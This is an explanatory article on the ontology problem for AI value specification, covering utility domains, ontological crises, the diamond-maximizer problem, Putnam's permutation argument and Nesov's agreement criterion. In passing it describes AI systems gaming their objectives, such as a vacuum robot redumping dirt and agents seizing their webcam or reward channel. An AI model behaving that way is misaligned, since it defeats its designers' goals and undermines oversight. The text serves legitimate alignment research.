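# The ontology problem for value specification: defining preferences without reference to the real world

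## Values, world models and epistemic states

The ontology problem for value specification is the difficulty of saying what a set of values refers to when nobody knows what the world is really made of, or when the agent acting on those values may replace its model of the world. An agent's "ontology" is the kinds of things and states that its model contains. The problem arises in decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research. A designer who wants a machine to act on human values has to state them, and the natural way is to rank states of the world, such as ranking people being alive and well above people being dead. Any such ranking assumes some account of what the world consists of. Physicists have replaced their account more than once, and a capable machine might do the same long after its designers have written down its values.

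In a 2010 online discussion, Vladimir Nesov proposed defining preference without mentioning the real world. Other writers would keep the reference to the world and repair it when it breaks, or make values refer to something other than physical states. Understanding the dispute requires a few ideas from decision theory, all of which a simple thermostat can illustrate. Its sensor reads either "cold" or "warm", and it can switch a heater on or off.

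### Preferences, utility functions and their domains

A preference compares alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference relation ranges over a specified set of alternatives, which in most applications exclude one another. Suppose the thermostat's designer cares about three states of a room, and prefers comfortable to stifling and stifling to chilly. The ordering is complete because it ranks every pair, and transitive because comfortable also ranks above chilly. Human preferences can lack either property. Someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dealer ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and thirty cents less.

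A utility function gives each alternative a number, higher for the more preferred one. Scores of 1 for comfortable, ½ for stifling and 0 for chilly represent the designer's ordering, and 100, 3 and −8 would represent it equally well. When outcomes are uncertain, the spacing between the scores also matters. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, combines a utility function with a probability function. It ranks each option by the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities.

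Every utility function needs a domain, the set of things it scores. The thermostat's domain has three members. A burst pipe is not among them, so its utility is undefined, which is different from being zero or some other low number.

Much depends on the domain over which preferences are defined. Economists commonly use bundles of goods, but whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. She seems to rank the results rather than the goods. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a similar difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. If the robot is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, it can do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Scoring it on having a clean floor removes that incentive. They also require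 the measure of success to cover states of the environment and never the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent could make that opinion perfect by deluding itself. The textbook default is therefore a domain of world states, which is the kind of domain that the ontology problem threatens.

### World models and ontologies

To choose between actions, an agent needs a model of what they lead to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes a compact one, the finite state model, which has a finite set of hidden states that the agent does not directly observe. At each time step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a hidden state that depends on that action, the previous state and possibly chance, and produces the agent's next input, which depends only on the new hidden state. One *n* × *n* matrix of transition probabilities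 for each possible action and one matrix of sensor probabilities fully specify a model with *n* hidden states.

The thermostat's model therefore needs two 3 × 3 matrices, for "on" and "off", and one 2 × 3 matrix for its sensor. If the heater always has the same effect, a single small table can hold the whole model and the designer's utilities.

| Hidden state of the room | Next state if the heater is on | Next state if the heater is off | Chance that the sensor reads "cold" | Utility |
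|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilly | Comfortable | Chilly | 1 | 0 |
| Comfortable | Stifling | Chilly | ½ | 1 |
| Stifling | Stifling | Comfortable | 0 | ½ |

A comfortable room produces either reading with equal probability, so one reading never settles which state the room is in.

In metaphysics, ontology is the study of what exists in the one world everybody shares. In computing, each model has its own ontology. Tom Gruber, in *Ontology (Definition)*, traces this usage to the 1980s, when AI researchers began to use "ontology" for a theory of a modelled world and also for a component of knowledge systems. The thermostat's ontology contains only three room states, and leaves out things like air and people. Another device could have a different ontology for the same room, and either could be wrong. When people in this debate speak of the "true" ontology, they borrow from the metaphysical sense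 and mean the set of things that a fully correct model would contain.

De Blanc argues that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, so designers will want agents that can upgrade their ontologies. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which its designers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function still exists, but the new model does not contain the states that the function scored. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

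### Epistemic states and optimisation problems

An epistemic state is everything an agent has to go on at a given moment. For the thermostat, this is the current reading plus whatever the designer built in about rooms and sensors. Nesov uses the term broadly, for everything an agent is as a mind, so a person's epistemic state includes her ways of reasoning as well as the facts she could recite.

The thermostat's epistemic state does not include the state of the room. A chilly room and a comfortable one can both produce the reading "cold", and the thermostat is then in the same epistemic state in both. What an agent should do can depend only on the information it has. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées and, seeing no traffic, starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. His choice was still rational,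 because he had no evidence that the door would fall.

An epistemic state and a preference together define an optimisation problem, which is to find the best available option. For the thermostat, simple arithmetic solves it. Suppose the device initially treats the three room states as equally likely, and only the state of the room after its next action counts. The reading "cold" rules out a stifling room and makes a chilly one twice as likely as a comfortable one, ⅔ against ⅓. Switching the heater on then yields a comfortable room with probability ⅔ and a stifling one with probability ⅓, for an expected utility of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = ⅚. Switching it off yields a chilly room for certain, which scores 0, so "on" is best. After the reading "warm", the room is stifling with probability ⅔ and comfortable with probability ⅓. Switching the heater on then leads to a stifling room for certain, worth ½,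 while switching it off has an expected utility of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅔, so "off" is best.

Raising the utility of a stifling room from ½ to 0.8 keeps the three states in the same order, and the best action after "cold" is still "on". After "warm", though, "on` is worth 0.8 and "off" is still worth ⅔, so the heater should stay on. The two utility functions therefore give the same best action in the epistemic state after "cold" but different best actions in the one after "warm".

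An optimisation problem also differs from any particular attempt to solve it. A thermostat with a faulty multiplication routine could have the first utility function, receive the reading "warm", and switch the heater on. It would have the same problem as an otherwise identical working thermostat but get the answer wrong. People also get the answer wrong most of the time, so a definition of preference that refers to what an agent *should* do differs from a record of what the agent does.

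### Strategies and programs

A strategy assigns an output to every possible input but does not specify how the agent computes it. With two readings and two actions, the thermostat has 2 × 2 = 4 possible strategies. The last column below gives each strategy's expected utility before any reading arrives, with the figure for a stifling room back at ½.

| Strategy | Action after "cold" | Action after "warm" | Expected utility |
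|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | On | Off | ¾ |
| Always on | On | On | ⅔ |
| Always off | Off | Off | ⅓ |
| Reverse | Off | On | ¼ |

The designer produced this ranking by thinking about rooms. But the four strategies mention only readings and switch positions, so someone who had never heard of rooms could use the ranking to pick one.

Four is an unusually small number of strategies. If the thermostat could respond to its last two readings as well as to a first one, it would have six possible histories and 2⁶ = 64 strategies. With histories of up to three readings, it would have 16,384 strategies. A person has too many strategies for anyone to list, and any argument that refers to "all strategies" treats them as a mathematical set.

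Russell and Norvig call the complete table of responses the agent function, and they separate it from the agent program, the implementation that runs inside a physical system. An experimenter could in principle reconstruct the table by trying every sequence of inputs and noting what the agent does. She would learn much less about the program, because many programs compute the same strategy. For example, two different programs for "Regulate" make the heater behave identically. One is a single line that switches the heater on if the reading is "cold" and off otherwise. The other stores the room model and the utilities and works through the arithmetic above each time a reading comes in.

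Whether both devices have the same preference is less obvious. The second contains an explicit ranking of room states, while the first has no representation of a room, no notion of comfort and no numbers. In *Agents*, a section of another AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth say that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the occupants of a room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that it has them. They add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer, and that calling an agent purposive is a modelling assumption that suits some applications and not others. This account is good enough for engineering, where people can ask the designer, but it is much less satisfactory when the agent is a human being, who has no designer to ask and whose preferences somebody hopes to give to a machine.

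### The 2010 exchange

That hope belonged to a small group who wanted to design what they called Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, and set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce such an AI. In the discussions of 2009 and 2010, the term, often shortened to FAI, meant an AI that preserves human preference. Such a system would have to keep its values stable while it learned, and perhaps while it rewrote its own code, so its designers could not assume that its world model would stay the same.

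On 15 March 2010, a member of the internet forum LessWrong posted "The problem of pseudofriendliness", which proposed splitting the task into smaller parts. One part was making sure that a machine interprets a goal as its human users do. For example, a machine told to save the people on an island from a rising sea might tie them to giant stakes above the waterline. The post had little success with readers, but it drew 83 comments, some of which discussed what it means for a system to have goals at all. Nesov held that a system's behavior, including its internal processes, determines its preference, even though its actions fall short of what that preference recommends.

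Another commenter, whpearson, doubted that an agent can have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology. For example, if the thermostat designer's preference is a ranking of "chilly", "comfortable" and "stifling", and a better model of the room has no such states, it is hard to say what has stayed fixed. Nesov replied that this was "the ontology problem in FAI" and thought he had a way to resolve it.

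His answer is the agreement criterion, under which two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done in each epistemic state. De Blanc would keep a utility function over states of the world and translate it whenever the ontology changes, so that "comfortable" has a counterpart in the new model. Values could also range over mathematical structures, whose definitions do not depend on any discovery in physics. Or they could range over the agent's own perceptions or beliefs, in which case the thermostat's utility function would score readings of "cold" and "warm" rather than the room itself.

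## Why values that refer to the physical world are hard to state precisely

A designer who uses the textbook default, a utility function over states of the world, faces at least six difficulties. Solving one can leave the others unsolved, though writers often treat them as a single problem.

1. The utility function can lose its domain.
2. A discovery can split a concept that used to be clear.
3. A program receives only sensor data, while the goal concerns something outside the sensor.
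4. A description, however long, can fit more than one set of things.
5. A definition written today must cover states that nobody can yet list.
6. Some valued things may have no clean physical counterpart.

### Losing the domain

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats everyday objects as basic. They obey something like high-school physics, and the people and pets among them follow a rudimentary psychology. The robot's utility function takes a list of these objects, with properties such as shape, and returns a number. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of a list of objects, so it raises an error and crashes the robot's controlling program.

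This is an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, and a crash is a fairly mild outcome, because the owner will notice it. Suppose a programmer prevents the crash by making the utility function return zero for any state it does not recognise. The robot now gives a probability of 0.999999 to the particle model and 0.000001 to the old household model. The expected utility of any action is then 0.999999 × 0 plus 0.000001 × the number of coins it would collect if the household model were true. The first term is zero whatever the robot does, so the robot bases every choice on the household model, which it believes is almost certainly false. Returning any other constant would have the same effect.

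### Discoveries that split a concept

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of specifying an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as physically possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition, so any remaining difficulty could not come from the complexity of human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. The utility of a whole history of the universe is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with each atom's time measured by its own clock.

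Even this was easy to get wrong. An early version of the page said the carbon atoms were bonded to three others instead of four, which describes graphite, until a reader queried it.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work covering AI alignment, sets the same goal in a time before nuclear physics, when the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In their agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object, which they label type 6, and the utility function counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent can consider only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms.

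In a universe like ours, none of the agent's classical-atom hypotheses directly represents the world. The agent must explain the results of quantum experiments, and the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. No one knows what it would actually do. As Arbital points out, its behavior would match that of an agent whose utility function counts only diamond made of fundamental carbon and gives every universe made of quarks the same score.

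A person who wanted diamonds, by contrast, would respond to the discovery of the nucleus by concluding that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and she would keep wanting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. Even a perfect method for rebinding would leave a question that the old definition cannot answer.

Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier, and it is radioactive, so a diamond made of it would slowly turn into nitrogen. A chemist who had never heard of neutrons could have identified carbon by the way it bonds or by its atomic weight, and would have had no reason to think the choice mattered. But carbon-14 counts as carbon by the first test and not by the second. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but he wrote it long after physicists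 discovered the neutron. A definition written before that discovery doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, so someone has to decide, and that decision determines what the agent will value.

Few people care which isotopes go into a diamond, but Arbital's parallel case, how much to care about chimpanzees, matters more to them. Most people's values include a category of persons, which they formed around whole human beings. Neuroscience breaks a human mind into parts and abilities, and chimpanzees share only some of these. They have a similar brain layout and a capacity for empathy, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Settling all of these facts would still leave open how much to care about chimpanzees. A machine that translated "person" into a list of brain regions would answer that question anyway, perhaps without anyone noticing that the question existed.

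Some cases remain clear when the ontology changes. Carbon-12 counts as carbon on any sensible reading, just as a human adult counts as a person. Arbital suggests separating the formal task of transferring clear cases to the new ontology from the task of identifying unclear ones and asking somebody about them. Only the second task requires a judgment about values.

### From sensor data to facts outside the sensor

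The diamond problem would remain even if physics were complete and everyone knew exactly what diamond was. The designer would still have to identify what represents diamond in the agent's model of the world, and the agent may have learned that model from sensor readings alone.

The standard illustration is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its outputs lead to its inputs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the next input. If the input comes from a webcam, the designers understand only the program's final output, because it predicts the bits the webcam will send. A successful program might contain a model of the surroundings that is accurate down to individual atoms, but the designers would not know the model's format or which parts of it represent diamonds.

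Arbital gives an extreme example. One accurate predictor might work by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and starts predicting AIXI's inputs. To measure the amount of diamond in AIXI's surroundings, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, which might not include a count of diamonds.

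Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the mismatch in general terms in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The goal is defined in terms of atoms, but the designers have to score a program paired with a record of the agent's interaction with it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to locate the goal's ontology in such a model, and which kinds of model make that possible. Finding atoms in a program that simulates atomic physics is a different task from finding them in one that simulates quantum physics.

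One advantage of scoring sensor data instead of the physical world is that, as de Blanc observes, the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the rest of an agent's ontology changes. But an agent that maximises pictures of diamonds can take over its own webcam and show itself such pictures. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same objection to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores agents by a reward defined on their observations. They expect the highest scorers to be agents that seize control of the observation channel.

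The designer therefore has to define the value in terms of what causes the sensor's readings, and specify which cause she means. Suppose she shows the agent a thousand labelled photographs and defines diamond as whatever caused them. Each photograph was caused by a stone, but also by a lamp, a lens and a photographer. If every stone was lying on black velvet under a bright light, then "a sparkling thing on velvet" fits the photographs as well as "carbon atoms bonded in fours" does. The thermostat has the same problem. Its designer meant the reading "warm" to indicate a warm room, and it usually does, but the more immediate cause is warm air touching the sensor. A candle under the sensor would produce the second without the first, and the history of readings doesn't show which of the two she meant.

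### Descriptions that fit more than one set of things

She might try to remove the ambiguity by listing more facts about diamonds, such as that they are hard, consist of carbon and are sold by jewellers, until only diamonds could satisfy the whole list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no list, however long, can remove the ambiguity.

His permutation argument needs only three objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* uses the sprinters Usain Bolt, Asafa Powell and Justin Gatlin, and a theory with three sentences: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. A reading of the theory assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to the phrase "is Jamaican". "Bolt is Jamaican" is true on a reading if the object assigned to "Bolt" belongs to the set assigned to "is Jamaican". The encyclopedia gives three readings.

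| Expression | Intended reading | Permuted reading | Number reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Usain Bolt | Justin Gatlin | 3 |
| "Powell" | Asafa Powell | Usain Bolt | 5 |
| "Gatlin" | Justin Gatlin | Asafa Powell | 4 |
| "is Jamaican" | Usain Bolt and Asafa Powell | Justin Gatlin and Usain Bolt | 3 and 5 |

All three sentences are true on all three readings. On the permuted reading, "Bolt is Jamaican" is true because "Bolt" now refers to Justin Gatlin and "is Jamaican" now refers to a set that includes him. On the last reading, the theory is about odd numbers.

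The trick works for any theory. Suppose a rule π shuffles the objects, sending no two to the same place. A name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set *S* now applies to the members of the shuffled set π(*S*). Since *x* belongs to *S* exactly when π(*x*) belongs to π(*S*), every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones. Three objects allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 shuffles, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and ten objects allow more than three and a half million. Adding sentences to the theory does not rule out any of these shuffles, because the new sentences are reinterpreted in the same way and keep their truth values too.

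Suppose a designer tries to specify a value by adding to the theory an instruction to give Bolt a medal. A machine that uses the permuted reading will accept every sentence the designer accepts, but it will give the medal to Gatlin.

Putnam was arguing about truth and realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), he held that anyone who believes in a world independent of our thinking faces two absurd options. Either an ideal theory, which passes every conceivable test, could still be false, or an ordinary word such as "cat" is massively indeterminate.

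A natural objection is that "Bolt" refers to Usain Bolt because he causes people to use the name. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, since a shuffle can also reinterpret the words "refer" and "cause" in the sentence "names refer to what causes their use".

David Lewis thought that something had to be wrong with an argument for such an incredible conclusion, and he offered a diagnosis in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). A constraint on reference is a fact that the right interpretation conforms to, whether or not anyone has written it down, rather than one more sentence that has to come out true. If causation fixes reference, then an interpretation that ignores actual causal links is wrong, however it reinterprets the word "cause".

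Lewis's preferred constraint on interpretation comes from the things words refer to. Most collections of objects are arbitrary, such as his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few follow real similarities and differences in nature, which makes them more eligible as referents. Fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible. Cats and pencils are less eligible because their definitions in terms of fundamental properties would be long, but they are more eligible than arbitrary collections, whose definitions would be far longer. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's theories true and giving their words eligible referents.

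In the sprinter example, eligibility rules out the permuted reading because of the group it assigns to the predicate "Jamaican". Being Jamaican is a real similarity between people, but little unites Gatlin and Bolt that excludes Powell. Eligibility does less to settle what the names refer to, since one sprinter is as natural an object as another. For names, Lewis could use causal descriptions and rely on eligibility to ensure that the word "cause" refers to causation.

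The reply is a persuasive account of how human words refer. It also helps with carbon-14, because having six protons is a more natural property than having six protons and any number of neutrons except eight. But Lewis accepted that a moderate indeterminacy would remain. His example, borrowed from Hartry Field, is Newton's term "mass", which could refer to either of two quantities in relativity about equally well. The values that people most want to give a machine concern things like persons and flourishing, which are far from fundamental physics, and several candidate meanings may fit these terms about equally well.

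Lewis inferred that something must constrain reference, since reference succeeds. A designer cannot make the same inference about a machine she has not yet built. She has to make its goal conform to the right constraint, so she needs to know what that constraint is.

### States that nobody can list

After the prankster changed the robot's world model, an engineer who had both models could in principle have written a mapping from arrangements of particles to coins. A designer working today has only the current model, but her definition must also apply to states described by theories that nobody has thought of yet.

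Physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century, so the success of current physics is not enough reason to dismiss the possibility that its ontology isn't the fundamental one. Arbital recommends designs that do not assume anyone knows the fundamental ontology. If a design does make that assumption, its builders should at least mark it clearly as one.

New physics is unlikely to be the first source of trouble. A realistic agent would switch between levels of detail as needed rather than model everything atom by atom, thinking about wings when it designed an aircraft and about atoms when it did chemistry. Long before it found a new particle, it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. That change could disconnect a utility function written for the old representation as thoroughly as new physics would.

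New technology can also produce states that a value specification doesn't list, even if our physical theories stay the same. Someone who wants everybody's views to count equally has a reasonably clear goal as long as each person has one body. If people could run as software, a voter could make a thousand copies of herself just before an election. The stated goal doesn't determine whether the copies get a thousand votes or share one. Wei Dai also mentions minds that merge into groups with no clear boundary between individuals, which would make it hard even to count the voters.

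Asking its programmers about unfamiliar cases would help the machine with many of them, but the instruction to ask has to refer to the programmers, who are also part of the physical world. In Arbital's example, a machine represents programmers as things made of carbon atoms. When its model changes and it finds only quantum fields, it can no longer identify anyone to ask.

### Things with no clean physical counterpart

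Carbon had at least one good counterpart in the new physics, but Wei Dai's larger worry was that some of the things people care about most may have none. Everyday human thinking divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter. In that picture, pain is something like a label on a person that shows an amount, and human values refer to that label. A list of particles and their velocities contains no such labels. Nobody knows exactly which patterns of particles amount to pain, or how to work out from them how much pain there is.

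Selfishness raises the same problem. A person can be selfish by treating the object marked as herself in her world model differently from all the others. An agent that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was made of.

Something can be real without being fundamental. Pain could be a complicated pattern of physical events and matter as much as it ever did, and the task would then be to find the pattern. But if the old ontology contains something that does not exist, it may have no clear counterpart in the new one. For example, many people's sense of responsibility seems to presuppose a free will that stands outside physics. On learning that human beings are physical systems, some deny that free will exists and others revise their idea of it until it fits, and physics alone does not determine which they should do.

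Wei Dai took seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and a mixture of heuristics need not correspond neatly to anything. Many people would also reject a translation that looked arbitrary, even if it gave an answer in every case.

### The objection from apples

Several readers of Wei Dai's post did not see a problem. One said he had no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another noted that physics undergraduates do not usually change their tastes in art after a first course in quantum mechanics. People seem to replace their ontologies all the time and still want what they wanted before.

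This is a good answer to the case of the lost domain, because it shows that an agent can learn particle physics without losing track of coins. Wei Dai himself explained how people do it. They keep their everyday model, leave their values attached to it, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. The robot crashed because the prankster removed its old model, whereas students who learn physics keep theirs. The apple example also counts against the more alarming reading of Putnam, since whatever connects the word "apple" to apples evidently remains in place after people learn chemistry.

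The objection is much weaker against the other difficulties. Apples are an easy case because nearly everyone who accepts atomic theory still agrees on which things are apples. The theory doesn't produce similar agreement on when a fetus can first feel pain, or on how much the pain of animals matters. Asked about these cases, one of the sceptics replied that the moral weight of a developing fetus lies on a sliding scale, and saw no crisis in that. That may be fine for a person, who can live with a vague answer for years, but a program that trades one outcome against another needs a position on the scale. Nor has anyone had to apply their everyday model of the world to a thousand copies of the same voter. And although people easily keep their concept of an apple when their theory of matter changes, that doesn't show a designer how to build a machine that does the same from sensor data.

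A more technical reply on the same page tries to close that last gap by arguing that a person's values were about the physical world from the start. The state of the world determines what appears in her mental map, and the map determines her verdict, so her verdict is a function of the physical state. But the step from world to map includes her mistakes. If the robot's camera cannot tell a steel washer from a coin, the combined function scores washers as highly as coins.

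Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most probing version of the objection in a comment on Arbital's entry. He argued that the problem was largely an artefact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and specify what diamond is within it. He thought this approach was a dead end for other reasons. A machine that had learned what a programmer is from its perceptions could repeat the learning process under a new physical theory or, more likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. It would therefore never be left with nobody to ask. Christiano still thought it was a real problem to get agents to care about things in the world. That problem would reappear in his proposal, because a machine that learns its concepts from perceptions has to learn them from something like the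 thousand photographs, all of which include the velvet.

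## The proposal to define shared preferences by agreement in every epistemic state

A designer who labels photographs of diamonds or writes out the bonds of a carbon atom is trying to connect something inside a machine to something in the world. Nesov thought the makers of a Friendly AI could do without that connection. He developed and revised the idea over time on his blog, Causality Relay, and in comments on LessWrong.

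### Copying a preference without understanding it

Nesov began from the view that the designers' job is to make a machine share their goals. In the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, another reader argued that the real work was getting machines to understand what people mean by imprecise instructions. Nesov replied that a machine could understand its makers perfectly, feel no inclination to help them, and use their atoms for something else. In Nesov's view, if a machine shared its makers' goals, the theoretical problem would be solved even if the machine was no cleverer than a cockroach. The other reader replied that a cockroach couldn't share human goals because it lacks the machinery to represent them.

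In Nesov's view, designers have to preserve human preference, but they can do this without knowing what it is. He thought this was fortunate, since people understand their own goals poorly. His analogy was a program that translates other programs from one machine language into another. The translator replaces each instruction with instructions that have the same effect on the new machine. If every replacement is correct, the translated program does exactly what the original did, even if the translator's author doesn't know what that was. Nesov thought a representative set of trivial tests could be enough to trust such a translator with a giant program on the first try.

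His opponent answered that real compilers need debugging on a series of harder and harder programs, and that a human mind differs from ordinary software in more than size. Nesov blamed most failures of this kind on incorrect or unclear specifications of the languages involved, but conceded that the analogy could illustrate his claim and not justify it. The concession matters because nobody has a specification of the "language" in which a human mind runs, and nobody can build the translator until someone specifies what the translation must preserve.

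Nesov's answer was preference, which he defined as what a person would want on reflection with unlimited computing power. This may differ from what she likes, wants or believes she wants today. He compared it to the meaning of a computer program, which the source code determines even though a reader may be unable to work it out in any finite time. whpearson asked whether a religious person with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. On Nesov's account she could, because her belief in souls is part of her epistemic state, and her preference covers what she should do both before and after she loses that belief.

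This leads to the agreement criterion, which Nesov stated only roughly. Two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done or thought in each epistemic state. He included thoughts because, for a mind considered as a program, choosing what to calculate next is as much a decision as switching on a heater.

In the thermostat example, one designer scores comfortable, stifling and chilly rooms 1, ½ and 0, and another scores them 100, 50 and 0. Both sets of scores recommend "on" after "cold" and "off" after "warm", so by this criterion the two designers have the same preference. A third designer, who scores a stifling room 0.8, has a different preference, although a test that used only the reading "cold" would not reveal this. A thermostat that modelled air molecules and had no concept of a room would still share the first designer's preference if its own preference recommended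 the same action after each reading. The comparison doesn't require translating "comfortable" into facts about molecules.

The criterion also changes the question about carbon-14, which the old definition of carbon left open. The possible epistemic states of a chemist who has never heard of neutrons include the one she would be in after reading a modern physics textbook. If there is something she should do in that state when a jeweller offers her a carbon-14 diamond, a machine with her preference should do the same. The proposal's great attraction is that the machine's designers don't have to anticipate the discovery of neutrons. However, the proposal depends on there being a fact about what she should do in a state she has never been in. whpearson objected that any agent given the whole epistemic state of a machine that wants only paperclips would want paperclips too, so all agents would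 seem to share one preference. Nesov granted that "technically stating this needs work".

### A fixed boundary around the mind

If an epistemic state is everything an agent is as a mind, the proposal has to specify where the mind ends. People do some of their thinking outside their heads, as when they add up figures on paper. Inside the head, low-level physical events unrelated to a thought can still affect it. Deciding which of these belong to the mind would require a theory of what brains and paper are made of, so the ontology problem would return in the definition of the agent. Nesov therefore said that the criterion needs a rigid boundary around the mind, and that a brain does not have one.

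A program is always in one of a definite set of states, and its code determines which state comes next for each possible input. A programmer can specify all of this without mentioning electrons or any other underlying physics. The approach Nesov called "ontological boxing" treats the agent as software running on an ordinary computer, so the definition of its preference doesn't depend on unknown physics.

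To apply the method to human beings, he used the example of an entire spaceship emulated in software. The agent has a sharp boundary because it is the whole program. If the crew have notebooks and pocket calculators, nobody has to decide whether a notebook is part of its owner's mind, because the program contains both. For every state the program could be in, the ship's preference covers what ought to happen on board. The method yields one preference for the ship as a whole, so a designer who wanted only the captain's preference would need another way to separate it from the crew's.

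A boxed agent has preferences only about its own thoughts and actions. It can still reason with concepts of the sea, other people or quantum fields, but this happens within the program. whpearson worried that minds with crude ontologies would judge what minds with accurate ones should do. Nesov replied that programs do not differ in ontology, because each works only with its own computations, which an observer may interpret as thoughts about an outside world.

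In another exchange on LessWrong, he argued for locating ontology in the mind because preference is already there, and because people can in principle formalise a human mind completely, which they cannot do for unknown laws of physics. The claim about minds is a large assumption, since nobody has yet turned a person into a program. But the contrast is fair, because researchers can study a living person and cannot study physics that nobody has discovered.

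Nesov illustrated this with a thought experiment he put to Wei Dai. Imagine someone who has spent her whole life in a sealed computer simulation with no view of the outside. She builds an AI there, and it gets out. She could not have given it any facts about its new surroundings or a list of the things worth having there. But she could have given it her own way of responding to discoveries, so that it explores the outside as she would want and treats what it finds as she would if she learned the same things. Nesov said that this redirects the problem of induction, the question of how past experience can justify expectations about what nobody has observed, to the agent's preference. The designer assumes nothing about the unknown, and the preference determines what to do as the agent discovers it. People building an AI in the ordinary world face a milder version of her problem, because they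 know some physics but can't tell how much of it will survive later discoveries.

### Ranking strategies

In April 2010, in a discussion that touched on whether the laws of physics might be uncomputable, Nesov stated the idea more mathematically. He treated an agent as a program and defined a "syntactic preference" as an ordering of the agent's possible strategies. The ordering covers every strategy that exists mathematically, whether or not anyone could arrange to observe it.

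The term comes from logic, where syntax concerns symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics concerns what the symbols are about. A preference for comfortable rooms over stifling ones is semantic, because it is about rooms. The thermostat's ranking of its four strategies (“Regulate”, “Always on”, “Always off”, then “Reverse”) is syntactic, because it refers only to readings and switch positions.

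A complete ranking contains more information than agreement about the best action. Four strategies can be ranked in 24 ways, six of which put "Regulate" first. Thermostats with any of those six rankings agree on what should be done after each reading. But one might rank "Always on" second while another ranks it last, and they would choose differently if a jammed switch left only the two constant strategies. Nesov thought that even a superintelligence could not always take the most preferable action. A preference that an imperfect agent can use therefore has to rank the strategies below the best one as well.

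Syntactic preference also differs from a copy of someone's behavior. The strategy a person actually follows is one entry in her ranking, and probably far from the top. Nesov said that an agent's strategy does not define its preference. He suspected that deriving the ranking would require studying how the person works inside as well as what she does.

### Bringing the world back as an interpretation

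A ranking of strategies is hard to reason about because people think in terms of the consequences of actions. Nesov next reintroduced outcomes without assuming anything about real physics. He imagined placing the agent program in every possible "world program", which runs the agent, gives it inputs, receives its outputs and ends with some outcome. Each strategy then produces one outcome in each world program, and the ranking of strategies becomes a ranking of these collections of outcomes.

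Two toy world programs show how this works for the thermostat. The room program simulates a room that starts out chilly. It sends the thermostat the reading "cold". If the thermostat responds "on", the room becomes comfortable, and if it responds "off", the room stays chilly. The particle program simulates a box of particles with an average speed of 9, and contains no rooms. It sends the reading "warm". The response "on" keeps the average speed at 9, and "off" lets it fall to 6.

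| Rank | Strategy | Outcome in the room program | Outcome in the particle program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulate | Comfortable | 6 |
| 2 | Always on | Comfortable | 9 |
| 3 | Always off | Chilly | 6 |
| 4 | Reverse | Chilly | 9 |

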